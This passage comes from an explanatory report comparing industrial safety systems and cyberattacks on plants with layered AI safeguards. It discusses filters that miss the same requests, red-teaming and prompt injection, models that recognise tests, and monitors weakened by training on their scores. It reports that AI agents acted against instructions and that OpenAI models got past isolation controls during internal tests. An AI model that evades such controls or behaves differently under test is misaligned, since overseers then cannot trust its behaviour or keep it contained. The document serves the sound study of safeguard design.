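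Marszal proposes duplicating the trip with analog parts. A second temperature sensor sends an electric current that rises with the temperature. When the current reaches a set value, a simple relay cuts power to the shutdown valve, which then closes by itself. The circuit contains no program, so an intruder who has frozen the digital trip cannot prevent the analog one from acting. Marszal's other safeguards include check valves, which let fluid flow in only one direction, and mechanical devices that stop a machine when it spins too fast. ISA's *Cybersecurity Related to the Functional Safety Lifecycle* (2017) similarly treated equipment without digital signals as immune to cyberattack.

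The analog copy does much less against ordinary faults, because it uses the same shutdown valve as the digital trip and its sensor sits in the same protective tube. If the valve sticks, both trips fail. In The 61508 Association's example, valves accounted for about four-fifths of a trip's PFD, so a second circuit ahead of the same valve would barely lower the PFD. Based on the reliability calculation, an owner would have little reason to pay for the safeguard that matters most against an intruder.

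A safeguard also needs to be independent in practice. The exhaust valves at Natanz had their own small controllers, but the main controller could change those controllers' settings.

### Two methods that start from the loss

Idaho National Laboratory, which ran the Aurora test, developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. Managers and engineers first pick the few events that would harm the organisation most. They trace the equipment, suppliers, documents and people on which each event depends, and then plan the attack as a capable intruder would. Finally they change the plant, preferably by physical means, so that this attack would fail. They assume throughout that a determined attacker will get into the network.

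For the reactor, the team would start with a ruptured vessel. To cause this, an attacker would need to control the feed, silence the alarm, block the trip and know how much gas the relief valve can release. That last detail might be stored on an engineering contractor's file server, which a security PHA review would not examine. The method also covers losses that a hazard analysis of one plant leaves out, such as damage to the controllers of 30 wind farms in one day. It takes so much work that organisations can use it for only a handful of events.

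Young and Leveson, who developed STPA-Sec at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that analysts look for unsafe commands whatever their cause. Analysts draw the plant as a set of human and automatic controllers that give commands and receive information. They identify when it would be dangerous to give each command, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon or continue it too long. They look for causes only after this step, and these may include a worn part, a confused operator or an intruder.

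Under this method, analysts would list "close the breaker while the generator is out of step" once, as an unsafe command, with both the Idaho laptop and the backwards transformer at BC Hydro among its possible causes. They would also list the command to isolate healthy centrifuges, which Stuxnet used at Natanz. The drawback is that a complicated plant yields a long list of unsafe commands, and the method does not rank them by priority.

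The security PHA review is the cheapest of the three methods for a plant that already has a good hazard analysis, but it misses whatever that analysis missed. The other two methods are better at finding those gaps.

### Whether the likelihood of attack can be a number

IEC 61511 requires owners to describe how likely security events are, and engineers disagree about whether anyone can. Cusimano and Gale, who work for a consultancy in the field, think it is difficult but possible. They divide likelihood into the threat, meaning how often a capable attacker will try, and the system's vulnerability to the attempt. They argue that the people who protect the Olympic Games have to make such judgments.

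Cusimano and Gale recommend a method called cyber PHA, in which a team visits the plant, examines its network and looks for undocumented connections and weak settings. They consider a questionnaire insufficient because it misses such details. Engineers, operators and computer staff then meet in a workshop and score each scenario for severity and likelihood. But Cusimano and Gale acknowledge that there is no database of how often cyberattacks occur, as there is for equipment failures, and that the scores mainly rank scenarios against one another.

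Their argument justifies ranking, but not multiplying an attack rate by a PFD as if both came from counting failures. Attack rates can change quickly. Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, reports that 34% of organisations in a SANS survey had an incident in their industrial systems in the past year, up from 22% a year earlier. The rate at which valves stick does not rise by half in a year. Attackers also respond to defences, so closing one way in may lead them to use another more often.

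Marszal's method and the Idaho method both avoid the problem by assuming that the attack happens. But a small plant that nobody has reason to attack may then face the same expensive requirements as a likely target.

A break-even figure, such as the reactor's one attempt per 35,000 plant-years, is easier to use because an owner can judge whether the true rate is probably above or below it without knowing the rate itself.

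### Separate or integrated safety systems

A wholly separate SIS has its own sensors, controller, network and engineering workstation, while an integrated one shares some of these with normal control. Integration is cheaper, gives staff one set of tools to learn, and lets operators see on their usual screens that a safety sensor has failed. Some security advice also depends on a connection. For example, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends an alarm for key switches in the wrong position, and that alarm needs a signal from the SIS.

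Separating the SIS from the normal control system is meant to stop an intruder in the control system from reaching the safety shutdown. Separate controllers alone do not achieve this. The Saudi plant had them, and the intruders reached the safety controllers over the network from an engineering workstation. Cusimano and Gale's sample drawing of an SIS includes connected equipment, such as a maintenance laptop and a handheld device for configuring instruments, that an intruder could also use to get in.

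SANS reports that intruders moved quickly through networks with weak internal divisions, and that similar intrusions were slower and easier to notice in well-divided networks. SANS sells security training, and its observation does not come from a controlled comparison, but it fits the Polish case, in which one undivided cellular network led from a wind farm to a heating plant.

A one-way connection resolves much of the dispute because it lets the SIS's readings reach the operator screens but blocks incoming commands. Engineers then need a dedicated computer to make program changes. It should be nearby, since the walk to the key switches seems to have discouraged staff at the Saudi plant from using them.

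### Patching software that is not supposed to change

Safety engineers have good reasons to leave working software alone. Assessors certify a particular version, and after any change engineers have to assess the effects and retest the system, often during a shutdown that may be years away. An update also goes to all the redundant processors, so a mistake in it can make them all fail together (a common-cause failure).

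Security engineers want updates as soon as a flaw becomes known. Software does not wear out, but it can become less secure without changing as attackers learn more about it. According to ISAGCA's overview, control systems can outlive their suppliers' support, and owners then have to protect them by other means. The part of IEC 62443 on patching is a technical report from 2015, so it is only advisory.

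The attacks in this period are only limited evidence that faster patching would help. Siemens had fixed the flaw in its relays a year before the Kyiv attackers tried to use it, and some gateways at the Polish wind farms had gone unpatched for long periods. But no patch would have prevented the Triton group's attack, which used a flaw unknown to the manufacturer, or the intrusions at the many Polish and American victims that had left factory passwords in place or controllers open to the internet.

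Owners can reasonably update firewalls and engineering workstations quickly, because the safety trip does not depend on them, and wait until the next shutdown to update the safety controllers. That delay is much harder to justify if an intruder can reach the controllers in the meantime.

### How many companies are prepared

The SANS survey of November 2026 is the most recent broad evidence on how industrial companies are coping. It covered 696 practitioners, according to *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026).

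| Finding | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation had an incident in the past year | 22% | 34% |
| Incident affected safety | 8% | 13% |
| Incident involved theft of intellectual property | 6% | 31% |
| Incidents detected within 24 hours | More than half | 41% |

Some of the change may reflect differences in who answered the survey. SANS had just over 330 participants in 2025, less than half the previous number, and a fivefold rise in theft in one year is hard to explain by attackers' behaviour alone. Published accounts also differ slightly on the rise in incidents, which was 1.7-fold according to Zorz but about 1.5-fold by Muncaster's percentages. Most of the incidents were very different from Triton. Stolen credentials and ransomware were the most common types, at 31% each.

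Only 15% of the practitioners, who would have to run critical processes by hand, said they could do so safely for more than 48 hours. Another 34% thought they were partly capable, and 40% did not know. Yet in a smaller sample of security chiefs, everyone who answered expected to keep operating if the company's office systems were completely compromised, and 62% were counting on manual control. The question to the chiefs did not specify 48 hours, so the answers are not strictly comparable.

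Manual operation kept the damage small in Kyiv and Minnesota, but few companies seem to rehearse it properly. The leaders said office security staff had to attend 83% of their exercises for industrial incidents, while plant managers, engineers and operators had to attend only 58%.

### Whether the new methods reduce harm

Of the organisations that test their recovery plans every year and fully include industrial systems in them, 46% expected to restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are the companies' own forecasts, and the gap may not be due to testing, because companies that test every year probably also have more money and better staff. In its 2025 survey, SANS found fewer financial losses and safety effects at organisations with mandatory security controls, but this difference may also be due to money and staff rather than the controls.

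There is less evidence for the three analysis methods. Marszal, who runs Kenexis, a consultancy that offers the security PHA review, writes that companies are adopting the review very rapidly but gives no figures. Nobody appears to have compared attacks or accidents at plants that use any of the three methods with those at similar plants that use none.

Such a comparison would be very hard to make. At the invented rate used for the reactor, a country with 1,000 such plants would have, on average, three accidents from attacks in 30 years. If a method halved the rate, there would be one or two, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

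Researchers could learn more from smaller questions, such as whether two teams reviewing the same plant find the same hackable scenarios, or whether skilled testers can find an attack route that the review missed. Individual safeguards are even easier to check. During a shutdown, engineers can freeze the output of a digital trip, send a high-temperature signal to its analog copy and see whether the valve closes.

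## What the cases imply for AI safeguards

Developers train AI models to refuse dangerous requests, and add filters that screen users' requests and the models' answers. Many arguments for these safeguards resemble the engineer's argument for three pressure sensors, in which each part has a known error rate and several parts together fail far less often than one. That argument depends on failures happening by chance, but some users deliberately look for requests that will get through, and researchers disagree about whether AI systems might work against their own safeguards.

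### Reliability arguments in AI safety

The main idea that AI developers have borrowed from safety engineering is defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one can fail without causing harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, recommends "layers of independent safeguards". One of its examples combines a safety-trained model, input and output filters, and a separate content monitor. Anthropic likewise planned four main layers to prevent misuse of its more advanced models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, extends the idea over a model's whole life, from isolation during research to protection against misuse after release.

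Engineers estimate the combined protection of a plant's safety layers by multiplying their failure probabilities, which works only if the layers fail independently. The same applies to AI safeguards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together one time in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, they still fail one time in ten, which is worse than a single technique that fails one time in a hundred.

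Few developers publish such a figure for their own safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, their safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike the rules in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead tracks capabilities that could lead to severe harm and requires stronger protection as those capabilities grow. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, placed a model at the framework's "Critical" level for the first time because the model could find and exploit security flaws. Like a security PHA review, the framework bases the required protection on the severity of the possible harm. A safety integrity level (SIL) also limits how often the protection may fail, which these frameworks generally do not.

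The frameworks are changing quickly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July provides for risk reports and outside review of them. Some frameworks also refer to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case doesn't need to contain a probability, but one that relies on several layers needs evidence about how often they fail together.

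| Argument for an AI safeguard | Assumption behind it | Where the assumption failed in industry |
|---|---|---|
| The filter misses only 5% of harmful requests | Nobody is looking for the 5% | Aurora: researchers closed the breaker before the relays could respond |
| Three filters together miss almost nothing | The filters miss different requests | Triton: one download could change all three processors |
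| A second model checks the first | The two models do not share a flaw | fast16: a second computer was likely to give the same wrong result |
| The model passed its tests | It behaves the same way in use | Saudi Arabia: the processors passed their tests after losing power, which had erased their memory |

### Three filters that miss the same requests

Suppose a company screens requests with three filters, each of which misses 5% of the harmful ones. A request has to pass all three to reach the model. If the filters fail independently, the share of harmful requests that gets through is

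0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 0.0125%, which is one in 8,000. Now suppose the filters tend to miss the same requests. Of the harmful requests that pass the first filter, 60% also pass the second, and 70% of those pass the third:

0.05 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.021

That is 2.1%, or about one in 48, which is nearly 170 times the first figure. Each filter can still miss 5% when the company tests it alone, so separate tests would not reveal the problem.

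These numbers are invented, but the problem they illustrate is the common-cause failure that engineers account for with β. Of the requests that any one filter misses, 42% get past all three, compared with the β of 15% that Hauge and colleagues proposed for pressure transmitters. Because the filters' misses overlap so much, the choice of a fourth safeguard depends more on which requests it misses than on how many.

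| Fourth safeguard | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| Similar filter: misses 5% of all harmful requests, but 80% of those that passed the first three | 1.7% |
| Unrelated check: misses 20% of harmful requests, whatever the others did | 0.42% |

Tested alone, the unrelated check looks four times worse than the similar filter, but in combination it lets through only a quarter as many requests. The analog copy of the reactor trip has the same advantage against an intruder, even though it adds little to calculated reliability. Dung and Mai therefore argue that researchers should often favour safety techniques that fail under different conditions, even if they are less dependable individually. For this reason, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal architecture that divides its safeguards among different mechanisms, models and organisations.

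*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how much real filters overlap, using seven layers that protected one openly available model. Researchers could compare fifteen pairs of layers, and in every pair the two layers tended to miss the same requests. The correlations ran from 0.30 to 0.75, where 0 means unrelated misses and 1 means identical ones. More requests got past the whole stack than multiplying the layers' individual miss rates would have predicted.

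The reason for the overlap is less clear. When the researchers compared only requests of similar difficulty, almost all of the correlation between different kinds of layer disappeared. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), apparently an account of the same experiment, describes two detectors that read the internal activity of the same model and were trained on the same examples. These two should have shared more flaws than any other pair. Their correlation was 0.646, only 0.026 above the level expected without a shared mechanism.

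The overlap may therefore exist mainly because some requests are hard for any filter to recognise. The company's joint miss rate is the same whatever the cause, but the remedy differs. A filter with another design will help if the existing filters share a design flaw. If the requests themselves are hard, almost any new filter will miss many of them too, and the company may need a safeguard that does not depend on recognising harmful requests. The experiment covered single messages to one model, so it is weak evidence about AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

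### Second opinions and test scores

Some developers use one AI model to check another, or take a majority vote among several. This resembles two-out-of-three voting, which software engineers learned decades ago works less well against programming errors than against hardware wear. Knight and Leveson compared programs that people had written separately from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem.

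Programs written by AI models also share failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents using 23 models. They again found substantial shared failure. In a larger study, Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 programming problems to twelve models. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

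Voting still helped in that study, but nobody was trying to defeat it. The result is weaker support for using AI models to guard against sabotage, because an attacker who finds an error common to several models can trigger it on purpose. Models may have the most errors in common when they share an origin. Dung and Mai note that developers can train a model on ratings from another model built from the same base. If both inherited the same blind spot, the rating model may approve the mistakes it is supposed to catch.

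A filter's test score can also overstate how well it will stop an attacker. If a filter blocks all 1,000 harmful requests in a test, the company can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 0.3%, but only if it drew those requests at random from the harmful requests the filter will face in use. An attacker breaks this condition by deliberately choosing requests unlike the ones in the test.

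Developers therefore also use red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack the safeguards. Red-teaming provides much better evidence about attackers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no problem does not mean the risk is low, especially when the testers had little time or access. It adds that models increasingly recognise some tests and behave differently in them. A high score may therefore reflect only how the model behaves during tests.

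### Malicious users

Industrial sabotage is most directly comparable to a user trying to get harmful help from a model. In the reactor calculation, a control failure creates the demand and a separate fault causes the missed trip. A malicious user's request both creates the demand and causes the safeguard to fail, because the user words it to get through. The two events are as closely linked as the rising pressure and the blocked exhaust valves were at Natanz.

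A filter's average error rate can hide how often it fails against determined users. Suppose that 99% of harmful requests are casual and the filter misses 5% of them. The other 1% are carefully prepared, and the filter misses half of those. The overall miss rate is 5.45%, barely above the rate for casual requests, even though the carefully prepared requests get through ten times as often.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had a fixed 2.1% chance of passing the three filters, an attacker would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about an 88% chance in 100. In reality, the chance changes because attackers can learn from each refusal. Some developers already report results over repeated attempts for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the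 success rate within ten attempts has fallen but remains relatively high.

The same review rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but vulnerable to some attacks. Both findings can be true because most people who ask for something harmful make little effort to disguise it. A company should therefore publish two figures for a safeguard, one for ordinary traffic and one for skilled attackers given a stated amount of time. Only the first is comparable to a probability of failure on demand (PFD).

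### The AI system as a possible adversary

An ordinary filter has no stake in what it lets through, but researchers disagree about whether the same is true of an advanced AI system under supervision. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who takes this possibility seriously, said in September 2026 that leading companies' AI agents had recently acted dangerously and against instructions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that during internal security tests, its models got past controls meant to isolate them.

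OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for those tests to measure what the models could do. The incident is therefore good evidence of the models' abilities but weaker evidence about ordinary use. A sceptic can reasonably say that breaking a rule while pursuing an assigned task is different from having a lasting aim of escaping control, though Bengio can reply that the damage may be the same.

The random-fault model can fail even if an AI system does not aim to evade its safeguards, because something else, such as training, can select for behaviour that they miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that monitoring can become unreliable when developers train a system on the monitor's own scores. The monitor's misses are then no longer random, even if no one intended this.

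If the sceptics are right, developers can treat a model's errors much like those of any other component, by measuring how often they occur. If Bengio is right, the failure rate depends on what the system does when it has an opportunity, and past averages may be a poor guide to it. Safety engineers faced a similar uncertainty about attacks, and two of their methods avoid it by assuming that the attack happens. AI developers can likewise ask which safeguards would still work if the system tried to defeat them. It is doubtful that a monitor built from the same model would, but limits on which computers the system can reach are more likely to work, provided that the system can't change them.

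Training methods may also fail together. Dung and Mai checked seven ways of making AI systems safe against seven conditions under which they might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions affect several methods at once. These include a sudden leap in what AI systems can do and a developer's unwillingness to accept the drawbacks of safety, often lower performance. The analysis was theoretical, with no measured failure rates, and it left out monitoring during use, which may fail for different reasons.

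### Limits of the analogy

AI companies have two advantages that plant owners lack. A company that runs its model on its own computers can change a filter for every user at once, while the owner of a safety controller may wait years for a shutdown to change it. The company can also attack its own safeguards thousands of times without endangering anyone. Safety engineers can learn from only a few publicly documented attacks on industrial plants, but a 2025 project crowd-sourced over 60,000 successful attacks on AI models. With that much data, a company can estimate how often attacks succeed, at least for attackers who resemble its testers.

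These advantages have limits. Developers can train a model to resist known attacks, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing "cat and mouse" contest in which attackers find new ones. A central update also reaches every copy of the model, so a mistake in it becomes a common-cause failure. And if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other people can run and modify their own copies, which the developer can't update or switch off.

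A plant's relief valve works even if an intruder controls every computer. Many AI safeguards lack this independence because they are software that has to judge whether something is harmful. The closest counterparts to the valve are often outside the AI system. For example, controls on the materials for a biological weapon, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes in defence in depth, can still stop someone who has already obtained instructions from a model. Harm that consists entirely of information, such as the disclosure of a secret, has no such barrier.

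Many AI systems also lack a safe state. A chatbot can refuse a request, much as a safety system can trip a plant, and a needless refusal usually does less harm than a needless refinery shutdown. But an AI agent that stops halfway through changing a hospital's computer system may leave it worse than before. Stopping also can't take back text that a user has already received.

OpenAI has introduced something closer to a trip for models under development. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes training in an environment without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the command. The automatic stop depends on monitoring to detect the breach, as a trip depends on its sensors. Training without internet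 access is more like a relief valve, because it limits the model without having to detect what the model is doing. A program can do a lot in 35 seconds, even though that may be a short time for a person.

### Ordinary errors

Some researchers hold that most of the harm from AI comes from ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, and that a preoccupation with adversaries could distract developers from these everyday errors. The record of industrial safety partly supports this view. Wrong settings and worn parts cause far more protection failures than saboteurs do, and extra pressure channels lowered the reactor's total risk even with attackers included.

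Reliability methods suit these errors well, because nobody times an invented fact to do the most damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that monitoring and filtering can prevent many kinds of unintentional harm. But it also reports a lack of evidence on how to measure the prevalence and severity of AI risks, so nobody can say with much confidence what share of the harm is accidental. A count of incidents would also give little weight to a rare attack with many victims. Even without attackers, a company that multiplies error rates as if the errors were independent will overestimate its safety, as the coding models' shared mistakes show.

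For most AI products, accidental errors are a reasonable first concern. The case for planning around an adversary is strongest where one successful attack could do great harm. Process engineers use the same criterion to decide where to spend money on security.

### AI inside industrial control

Plants are also starting to use AI. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the United States, published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. According to the agencies, some controllers already run small predictive models, for example to detect unusual readings, and owners use others to forecast when equipment will need maintenance. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are mostly confined to business networks.

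The agencies' firmest advice is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants. They say such AI is unreliable and may give operators a plausible but false answer. They warn separately that attackers could manipulate an AI system to get around safety measures. Either concern is reason enough for an owner to keep a language model out of the safety trip.

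The boundary is less clear for smaller models. The agencies list "maintaining a known safe state" among the possible uses of predictive models in controllers, which is close to a safety function. They also warn that AI systems may not meet the strict standards for safety certification, and that existing AI standards are mainly for office computing.

Where AI helps control a plant, the agencies recommend that a person approve important actions and that the plant be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Owners should set performance limits below which the AI system hands over control. These limits are a good defence against a model that gradually becomes less accurate as the plant changes, but a weaker one against false data, because a model that receives replayed readings, like those at Natanz, may appear to perform perfectly. The agencies' advice to train staff to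 check AI output against other sensors or their own senses would help more in that case.

They also prefer designs that send data out of the plant to the AI system without giving it a permanent way back in, much like a one-way connection from a safety instrumented system (SIS). The data still needs protection after it leaves, because network diagrams and control logic are valuable to attackers and an AI project may gather them in one place. The intruders at US water utilities in 2026 copied control programs one victim at a time. A central collection would have let them copy those programs all at once.

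Operators could also lose the ability to run the plant without AI. Manual work kept the damage small in Kyiv and Minnesota, but the SANS survey suggests that few companies could sustain it for long. The agencies warn that reliance on AI could further erode manual skills, and that false alarms from AI systems could distract operators.

Human approval is also a weaker safeguard if the person depends on the AI system for information. People tend to trust automated systems more than they should, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Suppose one AI system controls the reactor's feed and also explains alarms to the operator. If it misjudges the pressure, it may cause the surge and persuade the operator that the alarm is false. The alarm then provides no protection against that error, just as an alarm that relies on a control loop provides none when the loop fails. The SIS would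 still usually trip the reactor, as long as it has its own sensors and takes no instructions from the AI system.
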